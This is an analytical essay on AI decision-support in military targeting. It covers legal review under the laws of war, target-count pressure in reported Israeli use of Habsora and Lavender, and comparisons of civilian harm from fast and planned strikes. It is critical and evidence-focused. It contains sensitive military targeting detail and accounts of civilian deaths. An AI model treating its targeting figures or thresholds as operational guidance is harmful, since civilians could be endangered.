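The adviser reads the depot's target folder days before the strike. The depot must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage in the present circumstances. The adviser checks what evidence supports each claim and how old it is. If the tanks also feed a hospital's generators, the expected harm to patients belongs in the proportionality assessment. The adviser may suggest attacking the pumps instead of the tanks, or striking at night when the road is empty, and can send the folder back if information is missing.

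For the launcher, the adviser sits on the operations floor and relies on others' descriptions. Useful questions are short, such as what the crew has actually seen, who is on the road, and whether the commander's delegated authority covers this type of target and this much expected harm. The adviser may recommend waiting 40 seconds until a car has passed, and can state in advance what should make the crew abort. Most of the legal work happened earlier, when the adviser helped write the rules of engagement and the criteria for time-sensitive targets.

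In both deliberate and dynamic targeting, software may have influenced the decision before a lawyer reviews it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that these systems are harmless because a person formally decides. They explain how the duty of precaution applies within the six-phase cycle and examine the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023. They conclude that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. They also discuss how cognitive bias, system error and speed distort oversight. Their main case relies on disputed press reports, so it is better evidence of how the law could fail than of how often it has.

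Reviewing the software when a force acquires it does not solve the problem of legal review when time is short. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) think that Lavender could in principle pass such a review and that the difficulty lies in how forces use it during targeting. They also note that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later used it for targeting. They think such a change calls for a new review.

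### One adviser and 400 nominations

If one legal adviser is on duty at all hours and software nominates 400 targets a day, the adviser has on average 3.6 minutes to review each target. That is enough time to notice a missing entry, but not to check whether a warehouse still holds ammunition.

The adviser can do more good by giving some folders more time than others. The adviser could spend 800 of the day's 1,440 minutes on the 20 hardest cases, such as buildings with both civilian and military uses, at 40 minutes each. Another 160 could go toward changes to thresholds and rules, and the remaining 480 would cover a random sample of 24 other folders at 20 minutes each. If one in 20 of the other folders had a legal flaw, the sample would have a 71% chance of containing at least one flawed folder (1 − 0.95²⁴).

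That plan leaves 356 targets without an individual legal review. For these, the adviser has approved only a class and a method. Like a commander's approval of a classifier's criteria, that approval does not establish that a particular man belongs to the class. Wolf similarly points out that staff may study a factory carefully and the crew may still confuse it with a civilian factory nearby because they fly too high to tell the two apart.

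The record should show what the legal adviser reviewed. Stamping "No legal objection" on 400 folders makes it look as if the adviser gave 400 separate opinions. Commanders who rely on the stamp may believe that a lawyer has considered the civilians nearby, but they remain responsible for verifying the target regardless of the stamp.

Someone also has to control the settings that now replace part of the lawyer's work. The Articles of War essay on counterfire recommends that units specify who may change collateral damage parameters, no-strike lists and constraints from the rules of engagement. It also recommends that named people check at set intervals that these inputs are current, because one outdated setting could produce unlawful results across a whole unit even if every commander acts in good faith.

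### Putting numbers on legal judgements

Article 57 uses words such as "feasible" and "excessive", but software needs numbers. Vestner expects this to change the law in practice through what he calls mechanisation, in which staff carry out targeting by fixed digital procedures, and objectivisation, in which an open legal standard acquires measurable content. The treaty's wording would stay the same, but commanders would come to apply "doubt" as a confidence level and "excessive" as the result of a weighted comparison.

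Vestner points to tools that already put numbers on parts of a targeting decision. US forces estimate collateral damage with a five-level method that produces an expected number of civilian casualties, and one program estimates how many civilians are in an area from the types of vehicle there. Researchers have also built a model that assigns weights to civilian harm and military advantage. Vestner thinks commanders will apply the same numerical values to decisions they make without AI, and that allies who share systems may settle on a common set.

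A threshold could help people on both sides of the argument about speed, because lawyers can debate it before a war, soldiers can apply it within eight minutes and an investigator can examine it afterwards. A commander's unrecorded sense of what was reasonable leaves much less to examine.

A numerical threshold can also ignore how many people a precaution might save. Vestner suggests that staff might treat a precaution as infeasible if its chance of preventing harm is below a set figure, such as 20%, and the military constraints are severe. Under those constraints, a 20% threshold would rule out a precaution with a 15% chance of saving 200 people, which would save 30 on average, but allow one with a 25% chance of saving a single person. A formula that counted the people would be better, but someone would still have to decide how many lives justify an hour's delay. The US manual cautions that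 proportionality does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis, because civilian harm and military advantage are so unlike. Human Rights Watch objects more strongly because it believes operators cannot see when a system's statistical inferences are unreliable.

In March 2024, Vestner forecast the change from the way such systems work, and he does not claim to have measured it in any armed force. He acknowledges that states have a motive to resist it, because vague standards leave their commanders more freedom.

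### When software makes more checks feasible

If "feasible" depends on what staff can do in the time they have, a tool that lets them do more in that time raises the standard. A force whose computers can compare an aimpoint with the whole no-strike list in seconds can hardly call that check impracticable, even when the target is a launcher. Vestner adds that software can simulate several ways of attacking and help staff find the one that endangers the fewest civilians. Wolf sees no inherent reason why a system that uses AI must produce more false positives than people do.

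US commanders must assess the information available to them in good faith, and systems such as Maven increase what is available. The Articles of War essay on counterfire argues that, although the law does not oblige a force to adopt any particular technology, a commander who never learned to use a tool the force has fielded may fall short of the good-faith standard. Commanders need not accept the tool's recommendations, but they must understand it well enough to know when to doubt it.

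As worded, the duty to take precautions depends on what is practicable for the force concerned, so it would vary between enemies. A militia with paper maps could lawfully skip a check that its better-equipped opponent must make. Richer forces have some reason to complain about this, but they also get the military benefit of the tools that make the extra checks possible.

The standard for feasible precautions rises only for the work that the software does well. Suppose the software cuts the time needed for the no-strike comparison and a first collateral estimate from five minutes to one, when staff have eight minutes to act against a launcher. They could use the four minutes saved to watch the road for civilians. If they use them to strike a second launcher instead, they will need to explain why watching the road was not feasible.

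## Measuring a targeting staff by the number of targets it produces

A staff that uses four spare minutes to strike a second launcher can report two strikes. If it uses the time to watch the road for civilians, it can report only one, because nobody records the people who drove past unharmed. A commander who judges staffs by the number of targets they produce therefore rewards the second strike.

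Goodhart's law describes this problem. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them to control the economy. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops working well once people adopt it as a goal. As long as nobody's career depends on it, the number of targets on a list is a rough guide to how much a staff knows about the enemy. When superiors start asking for a higher number, staff can raise it by studying the enemy harder, which takes the longest, or by splitting one base into ten targets, accepting weaker evidence or checking less.

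Target counts are appealing because they are available the same evening and a headquarters can add them up across units. The military effect of strikes takes longer to appear and is harder to establish. An enemy offensive may stall three weeks after strikes on its fuel depots, and analysts may still disagree about whether the cause was a lack of fuel, the weather or a change of plan. Software makes counting easier still because it records every nomination, and it can produce more of them with almost no extra effort.

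### Doubling the count

Suppose that software nominates 100 targets and 90 are valid. The commander asks for more, and 60 of the next 100 are valid.

| | First 100 | Next 100 | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Invalid | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Share valid | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The number of targets has doubled, but valid targets have increased by only two-thirds, and there are five times as many invalid ones. The overall validity rate of 75% is higher than the second batch's 60%, which is the figure a commander should use to decide whether that batch was worth having.

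When software ranks candidates by score, validity falls as the list gets longer because the added candidates are weaker. Validity need not fall if the extra nominations come from new evidence, such as a sensor over a district that nobody had watched before.

Invalid nominations do the most harm when they also overload the reviewers. If reviewers with two hours for each folder catch 80% of errors, two of the ten invalid targets in the first batch get through. If the larger batch leaves them so little time that they catch only 40%, 30 of its 50 invalid targets get through. Mistaken approvals then rise fifteenfold while output doubles.

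### When every extra target is valid

Even when a target list is perfectly accurate, each added target can be worth less as the list grows. Suppose the best target is worth 100 points to the campaign and each later one is worth 2% less than the one before. The hundredth is worth 13.5 points and the two-hundredth 1.8. The first 100 strikes are worth about 4,340 points and the next 100 about 575, so doubling the number of strikes increases the total effect by 13%.

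Later strikes bring less advantage to weigh against the civilian harm, which affects whether they are proportionate. If each strike is likely to kill two civilians, the first brings 50 points of advantage for each expected death and the last brings less than one. No formula determines when the harm becomes excessive, but a judgement that was right for the first target can't be assumed to hold for the last. Earlier strikes can make the advantage recorded in a target folder out of date, even if every fact about the building is still correct.

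The value of each additional target does not always fall steadily. In the earlier example of the supply trucks, only losses after the first 150 reduced deliveries. A commander may also reasonably argue that a minor target is part of a larger attack and contributes to its advantage, but would then have to show that the larger attack needs this target. The number of targets already struck is not evidence of that.

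### Israel's target production

The most detailed public account of a staff under pressure for numbers comes from two investigations by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, published in November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community to describe Habsora ("the Gospel"), a system that recommends buildings to attack. AI Incident Database's *Lavender* (2024) reproduces much of the later investigation, in which six intelligence officers who had served in the war described Lavender, a system that rates people. The Israeli military rejects the central claims of both investigations.

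The best-known production figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, who set up the Targets Administrative Division in 2019 as the Israeli military's chief of staff. He later told the news site Ynet that the division generated 100 new targets a day in the May 2021 war, whereas Israel had at times created 50 a year in Gaza. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold rise in the rate.

Kochavi had made a much smaller claim in November 2022. According to JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month as it did in a year'* (2022), he told a conference that the Intelligence Directorate was producing a year's worth of targets in a month, a twelvefold rise. The two claims may cover different fronts and periods, but the figure of 50 a year is also hard to reconcile with the number of targets Israel attacked in Gaza. The daily averages are calculated from totals given by +972 Magazine.

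| Campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

At 50 a year, Israel would have created fewer than 100 targets between the 2012 and 2014 campaigns, yet it struck more than 5,000 in 2014. Some were probably on older lists, and troops must have found many during the fighting. So Kochavi's 50 can only have covered a narrow category, perhaps fully developed targets produced in quiet years. The "machine" he described also seems to have been the whole division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers using AI, so the figure of 100 targets a day is poor evidence of what the software could do by itself.

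Published figures also blur the difference between creating a target and striking one. In Democracy Now!'s *Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), Yuval Abraham, the investigations' author, said the division had created 12,000 targets during the war. The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI to quickly identify and strike new Hamas targets* reports that the military had struck more than 12,000. These may be two separate totals that happen to agree, or one total described in two ways.

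### Pressure, thresholds and seconds of review

Israel Defense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* reports that an official aim of the new division was to increase the rate of target acquisition, though the same sentence mentions the importance of each sector. One person who worked there told +972 Magazine that the staff followed a checklist and had no time to look deeply into a target. "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate," the person said. Abraham told Democracy Now! that a source had contrasted this with being judged on quality.

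The Lavender investigation describes several ways of producing more targets without learning more about the enemy. An officer it calls B. said superiors shouted "Bring us more targets", and that the staff lowered the threshold for attack on days when nobody scored high enough. The list peaked at 37,000 people, but its length depended on how broadly the staff defined a Hamas operative. B. said that with a broad definition, the software added police officers and civil defence workers.

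Another source added about 1,200 people to a home-tracking system like "Where's Daddy?" on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

B. also described changes in the limit on how many civilians the staff could expect to kill alongside a suspected junior militant. The limit was 15 at first. It then fell to five, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home, and superiors later raised it again. A limit on civilian deaths affects output as directly as a score threshold does, so a headquarters that is short of targets has a motive to relax both.

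According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90% of them accurate. That result applied to the threshold and definition in use when they drew the sample. If the staff later lowered the threshold, the people this added were probably more like the second batch in the worked example, and the 90% figure did not apply to them. The check also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

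B., a source for the reported 20-second checks, made them by listening for a male voice. He attributed most of the mistakes to phones that operatives had passed to relatives or other people. At 20 seconds per name, one reviewer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 74,000 hours at two hours per name. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

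Three sources said that the air force used only unguided bombs on the junior operatives, to save expensive weapons. If so, the army put a low value on these targets when it allocated munitions. Yet the reported limits allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The strikes would have been much harder to justify as proportionate if the assessment had used the same low value.

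### The military's denial and the limits of the evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a rebuttal in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. The IDF describes Habsora as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says neither can select a target or be the sole basis for identifying one. Its procedures require an analyst to examine each suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm. The procedures do not allow strikes by category.

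Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the military's and the officers' accounts partly compatible. Both describe software that gathers data and presents it to a person, but they differ on whether serious analysis followed. A description of procedures cannot settle this, because the officers say that practice departed from them. In November 2023 the military advertised Habsora as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace", but it later described the system more modestly.

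The officers' testimony has weaknesses too. The officers are anonymous, and no outsider has published the logs that would show how long reviews took. Abraham told Democracy Now! that Israel's military censor had vetted his article and that his knowledge was partial. The accounts also conflict. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, but others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks. If both are right, the approval came as the bombing was ending. B. recalled running out of targets quickly, but another officer said there were always another 36,000 waiting.

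Pressure for numbers is the best-supported claim, because Kochavi and the military's spokespeople boasted publicly about the pace. The accounts of changing thresholds and the 20-second figure rest on a few people's memories, and may be accurate for one operations room but not for all of them. The Jerusalem Post has relayed a report that senior Israeli officers debated whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny.

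### The body count in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam fought an enemy without a fixed front line, so they could not measure progress by ground taken. General William Westmoreland's strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and his headquarters counted bodies to see whether it was working. The count then became a way to compare units and officers. Units could raise it by fighting well, but also by exaggerating or by reporting dead civilians as Viet Cong.

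In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, nearly 15 bodies per weapon. Fighters often carried off the weapons of the dead, which explains part of the gap. Many critics concluded that a large share of the dead had been civilians. The retired general Douglas Kinnard later surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, and most said that units often inflated the body count (*The War Managers*, 1977).

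Common Dreams relays similar testimony from Gaza. A battalion in Rafah reportedly killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded all of them as terrorists, although an officer from the unit said all but two were unarmed. Another source said brigade figures would have implied the deaths of "200% of Hamas operatives in the area".

Faking a target nomination is harder than faking a death in a body count, because software records the time and source of each nomination. But staff can still inflate the number of targets by loosening the criteria for a target, and the database will look orderly.

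### Strike tallies over Iran

During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command published running totals of targets struck. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the opening attack was twice the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq, NDTV reported. *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, reports that Central Command credited AI-assisted systems for the pace and argues that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. That argument goes too far for the first day, when most targets came from lists that staff had years to check, though they may not have done so.

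A cumulative total can only rise, so every briefing appears to show progress. The total rises by one whether the target is a launcher about to fire or an empty office. If Central Command logged the school in Minab as a target struck, the school was counted too. Cooper's comparison with 2003 also concerns the size of the attack, and a larger attack may mean only that the enemy had more buildings.

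Armed forces measured themselves by numbers of targets before they had software to nominate them. Levitt, in *Israeli Air Force Re-Organization Aims for Expanded Capacity*, reports an Israeli plan from the decade before the Gaza war to increase tenfold the number of targets the air force could hit in wartime.

### Doctrine on servicing targets

The U.S. Air Force holds as a basic tenet that a target matters only to the extent that it supports enemy capabilities or actions the commander has to affect. The Air Force's warning about "blind target servicing" follows from this tenet. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise measure a target's importance by its potential contribution to an objective, and they define an effect as a change in the physical state or behaviour of the enemy system.

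Some of the most useful work would not appear in a strike count. The Air Force gives the example of a commander who, before a war has started, wants to stop an enemy from receiving satellite images. Diplomats might persuade the country that sells the images to stop, or the government might buy them up. Either would keep the images from the enemy without adding to the targeting staff's total.

### The case for counting targets

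Commanders need to know how many targets they have. Israeli sources told Abraham that the air force ran out of targets about three weeks into the 2014 war, which lasted another month, and that political pressure to keep bombing continued. A force in that position is likely to start accepting worse targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains that Israel created its targeting directorate to avoid such a shortage by building a bank of militant targets before any conflict.

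A large stock of targets can also make a campaign more careful. A commander who needs to strike 100 targets and has 500 validated ones can leave out those next to apartment blocks, or wait for a night when a building is empty. With only 100 on the list, each target rejected leaves the commander one short. The surplus helps only if commanders use it to be selective. A senior Israeli officer said in 2023 that the military could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. But if B.'s account is right, some staff were lowering thresholds later that year to find more.

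Managers also need a daily count of nominations to decide how many reviewers, sensors or weapons to provide, and no one can calculate an error rate without knowing how many targets it covers. These are good reasons to record the count and plan with it, but not to use it to rank analysts, set a daily quota or tell the public that a campaign is succeeding. The pressure is also much less likely to affect a stock of targets that analysts build in peacetime, with no deadline, than one they must refill every night.

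### Better measures

Four other measures come closer to what a commander wants to know, though staff could distort each of them.

| Measure | What staff would record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on objectives | The predicted change in what the enemy can do, and the change observed | The enemy may have changed its behaviour for other reasons |
| Share of nominations rejected | Refusals and their reasons, by type of target and score | Staff can add hopeless nominations to make reviewers look strict |
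| Errors found later | Targets whose identity or function turned out to be wrong | The number stays low if nobody looks |
| Age of evidence | The date when someone last checked the target's function | A routine edit can make an old record look new |

Effect on objectives is the most important measure and the slowest. According to Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, Israel's Military Intelligence prepared for war with Iran by setting the elimination of Iran's rocket array as a goal, then spending months listing the factories, stores, launchers and people on which the array depends. Asked whether bombing buildings achieves much, a military source compared it to making Israel's own intelligence directorate work without its headquarters. The implied prediction, that losing buildings would disrupt Iran's work, is plausible, and staff can test it by counting the missiles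 Iran fires each week. They would need other evidence too, because a fall could mean that Iran was saving its missiles. US staffs already write down the effect they expect from each developed target, so they can compare it with the result.

The rejection rate is available much sooner. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, they should refuse 8% of the first 100 nominations in the worked example and 20% of all 200. If the rate is still 8% after 200 nominations, they have refused only 16 targets, and at least 34 of the 50 invalid ones have passed review. A commander who demanded a high rate would get more refusals, but not necessarily better review.

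Errors found later include the cancelled strikes mentioned earlier and mistakes discovered only after an attack. If a force strikes 40 buildings listed as full ammunition stores, imagery should show secondary explosions at many of them. If it shows explosions at only five, the listing method is doubtful, even though some of the ammunition may have been moved before the strike.

The average age of the evidence can hide targets that rest on old records. If 900 targets rest on evidence one month old and 100 on evidence ten years old, the median age is one month and the mean is about 13 months. Counting the targets whose evidence is older than a fixed limit would alert a commander to a record like the one for the Minab school, but neither average would.

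The second review of a random sample, suggested earlier as a test of reviewers, could also measure the quality of nominations. Staff would draw 30 folders at random from the highest-scoring batch and 30 from the lowest. At the validity rates in the example, a thorough check would find about three invalid targets in the first sample and 12 in the second. At two hours a folder, checking all 60 would take 120 hours, or half a day for ten reviewers on duty around the clock. The people who draw and check the samples should not answer to the officer who reports the target count.

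## Checking fast and slow strikes against civilian harm

Checking a sample of target folders shows a commander how many nominations were wrong according to the files. Learning whether faster targeting kills more civilians requires comparing what happened on the ground after fast strikes and after planned ones. In Iraq in 2003 and Afghanistan from 2006 to 2008, before software nominated targets, investigators traced much of the civilian harm from US bombing to hurried strikes. Their findings are limited evidence about the effect of reduced review, because hurried strikes also hit different targets in different places.

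### Strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States made 50 rapidly planned air strikes on senior Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. Human Rights Watch, whose researchers spent a month in the country, studied four of the strikes and found that they had killed 42 civilians. It concluded that attacks on leaders had probably killed more civilians than any other part of the air war.

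Planned strikes did much better. US Central Command had estimated the collateral damage for its preplanned targets many months before the war, and in most cases Human Rights Watch found little harm to civilians. For targets that emerged during the fighting, staff made a quick estimate using software. A Defense Department source told the organisation that staff had not adequately estimated the damage from every leadership strike because they thought they lacked time.

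The intelligence was poor as well. Staff located leaders largely through their satellite phones, whose positions were accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could be anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. It was also not clear how staff knew who was holding the phone. More review time would not have made the location more precise, though a reviewer might have refused to bomb a crowded neighbourhood on that evidence.

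Human Rights Watch also counted Iraqi troops in the field as emerging targets in the same war, and found no civilian casualties directly related to air strikes on them except where aircraft used cluster bombs. Staff chose both groups of targets quickly, but tanks in the field are easier to identify than a man with a phone, and fewer people live near them.

Planned strikes also killed civilians, sometimes after senior officials had reviewed the targets and accepted the expected deaths. Central Command drew up a list of 24 to 28 targets with high collateral estimates, briefed the President on them and struck 20.

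If all 50 strikes had killed as many people on average as the four studied, the total would be 525 deaths, but the researchers probably went where people had reported casualties, so the other strikes may have killed far fewer people each.

### Planned and rapid-response strikes in Afghanistan

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) compares planned and fast strikes more directly. Its researchers built a database of every reported air strike in Afghanistan from November 2005 to July 2008. They took bombing data from US Air Force daily summaries and death counts from the United Nations, Afghan human rights monitors, an aid-agency security office, hospitals and the press.

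| Period | Air strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 |
| January to July 2008 | 12 | At least 119 |

In 2006 and 2007, only one planned strike each year caused civilian casualties. High civilian losses nearly always came from rapid-response strikes, often made to support ground troops under attack. In July 2008, a strike on a "target of opportunity" killed 47 people at a wedding in Nangarhar province.

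Two of the 35 harmful strikes, about 6%, were planned, but that share does not show how often planned strikes caused harm. If planned strikes made up 6% of all strikes in those two years, they were about as likely to kill civilians as fast ones. If they made up half, a fast strike was about 16 times as likely to kill civilians. The comparison therefore depends on the total number of planned strikes, which would be hard to recover from the daily summaries because, according to Human Rights Watch, they are often vaguely worded.

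NATO and Central Command disputed the organisation's death counts, according to AIN's *Report Scores Civilian Deaths, Shortcomings in U.S./NATO Afghan Air Ops* (2008). AIN also wrote that preplanned missions had caused no casualties, but the original report noted two exceptions.

The kind of fast strike also matters. Most of the cases involved the US-led counter-terrorism mission rather than the NATO force. That mission relied on small, lightly armed special forces teams in the south and south-east, where the insurgency was strongest. When insurgents are about to overrun such a team, its members may be killed before a fuller review is finished.

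A change of rules in July 2007 is better evidence that commanders can make fast strikes safer. US and NATO forces in Afghanistan announced that they would use smaller bombs, delay attacks that might harm civilians and leave house searches to the Afghan army. Air strikes killed about 39 civilians a month from January to July and about 10 a month for the rest of the year, even though the tonnage of bombs rose. Human Rights Watch attributes only part of the fall to the new tactics. Civilian deaths then rose to 17 a month in early 2008 as bombing increased sharply.

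### More time to watch

CNA, a US research organisation, reports that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as engagements by manned aircraft, even though a drone can circle over a target for hours and a jet may only pass over it. CNA blames a failure to deal with factors other than the aircraft, such as planning and training.

The figure comes from a classified study by Larry Lewis, and the public can read only its executive summary, as Just Security notes. Outsiders therefore can't check whether drones and jets were used for similar missions. The year the figure covers came after new measures to reduce civilian casualties, and drone strikes rose steeply during it, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013).

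That page quotes The Guardian as writing that drones caused ten times more civilian casualties, which is a different claim. If 10% of 100 drone engagements and 1% of 1,000 manned engagements harmed civilians, each group would have ten harmful engagements, even though each drone engagement was ten times as likely to harm civilians.

### Mosul and Kabul

Two well-known strikes show how rushed decisions fail in different ways. In March 2017, Iraqi troops fighting in west Mosul asked for help against two snipers on a roof. A US aircraft dropped a single guided bomb, and the building collapsed on families sheltering inside. The US military's investigation counted at least 105 civilian dead. It concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building, which some residents disputed. It also concluded that nobody on the attacking side had known about the families.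 The crew hit the right target, but the attackers had failed to detect the civilians below.

In Kabul in August 2021, days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members at the airport, a drone crew followed a white car for about eight hours and then destroyed it. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the US Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had played a role. The inspector general also pointed to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The crew had more time than many reviewers get for a planned target, but everyone involved was testing the same mistaken idea.

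Planned strikes can fail as badly, as the one on the Minab school did.

### Separating speed from the kind of strike

A raw comparison of fast and slow strikes can mislead. Suppose that any strike in a village has a 20% chance of harming civilians and any strike in open country has a 2% chance, however long the review took.

| | In villages | In open country | Expected to harm civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
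| 100 fast strikes | 80 | 20 | About 16 |
| 100 planned strikes | 20 | 80 | About 6 |

Fast strikes look nearly three times as harmful as planned ones, although review made no difference. The bias can also run the other way. If planners handle the headquarters in the middle of a capital while crews look for vehicles in the desert, planned strikes include the harder cases, and a raw comparison understates the harm caused by skipping checks.

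A fairer comparison would match strikes by type of target, weapon, number of civilians present and danger to friendly troops, then check whether those with less review did more harm. The public studies of Iraq and Afghanistan don't do this, but they give good reason to worry about two kinds of fast strike, those on individuals located by weak intelligence and those that support troops near homes.

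### What an assessment after a strike can detect

Overhead images are good for showing whether a weapon hit and whether the target still works, but they don't show who was under a collapsed roof or whether a man lying dead on a road was a fighter.

To confirm civilian harm, an assessor has to establish that a strike took place at the reported time and place, that people were there, that they were civilians, and that this strike killed them rather than some other weapon. Assessors can miss genuine cases at each step. If they confirm 80% of the genuine cases that reach each of the four steps, they confirm only 41% overall (0.8⁴).

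Damage assessment is harder when the fighting moves quickly. In 2003, a senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the process was "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. The organisation argues that a working system would have shown that the strikes on Iraqi leaders were failing well before the fiftieth. An August 2003 US Air Force review of the war in Afghanistan found no mechanism for measuring how well time-sensitive targeting performed.

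The Pentagon's later records were more numerous but not much more thorough. In 2021, an investigation by Azmat Khan in The New York Times drew on more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State. Investigators had visited the strike site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. Assessors who rely on the same kind of video that misled the crew will tend to repeat the crew's mistake.

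An inquiry can also confirm civilian deaths and find nothing to correct. The Intercept, a US news site, reported in an article carried by Sahan Journal that the Pentagon acknowledged killing a woman and a child in an April 2018 strike in Somalia but found that staff had followed standard procedures. Here too, months of target development had not revealed who was in the vehicle that day.

### Why military and independent counts differ

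Working from local reports, Airwars arrives at far higher totals than the US military.

| Campaign | Civilian deaths accepted by the military | Airwars' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 5 | 91 to 167 |
| Iraq and Syria, against Islamic State | 1,417 | At least 8,300 |

The figures for Somalia come from Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which includes deaths that the military has confirmed or that two or more credible sources reported near a likely US action. The figures for Iraq and Syria come from Airwars' work on deaths since 2001.

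US Africa Command, which runs the strikes in Somalia, has a reasonable argument for its lower count. Hiiraan Online's *Pentagon denies causing civilian casualties in air strikes over Somalia* reports that the command told critics its assessments use intelligence methods that outside groups lack. An intercepted call, for example, might show that a man whose neighbours called him a farmer was also a fighter. Local reporters may also blame an American drone for a shell that another force fired.

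The command also requires more proof. In October 2026, it announced that it could not link its strikes near the town of Jamaame the previous November to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths, because the evidence did not show that a link was more likely than not. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, the command did not specify whether it had interviewed victims or hospital staff. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 deaths in the area, but its data also covered ground fighting. A claim that fails this test may still be true. The command has denied deaths and later accepted them, and it told The Intercept (2020) that it was reassessing several earlier strikes in light of Airwars' findings.

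Commanders' rules can also lower the official count of civilian deaths. Experts told The Intercept (2019) that looser standards for choosing targets could lead the military to record dead civilians as combatants. Such a change would allow more strikes and make them look safer for civilians in official statistics.

Undercounting civilian harm does little to distort a comparison of fast and slow strikes if investigators miss the same share after both. But if they find 60% of the harm after planned strikes and only 30% after fast ones in contested villages, fast strikes that do twice as much harm will look as safe as planned ones. Military records can show which strikes staff planned in advance, and outside monitors often have better access to families, but few people can combine the two sources.

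### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published the first detailed attempt to compare civilian harm in one country before and after the US military began using AI to find targets there. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) divides the two periods at December 2017, when Project Maven's image-recognition software reached a US special forces base in Somalia. The date comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on each side, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

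| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

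The rise in risk per strike is less certain than it appears. One strike in seven is about nine of the first 64, and one in five is about 31 of the next 153. Even if the risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

Around the same time, in March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted rules requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Oladipo (2026) describes the same loosening of approval and certainty standards in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*.

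Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 14 US strikes in Somalia in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The largest proportional increase came in 2017, when the software was in place for a month at most.

The new rules took effect about nine months before the dividing line, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. Splitting the data at March and December 2017 would give a better idea of what changed when Maven arrived, although few strikes would fall in the middle period. The split would still not show which strikes used the software, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

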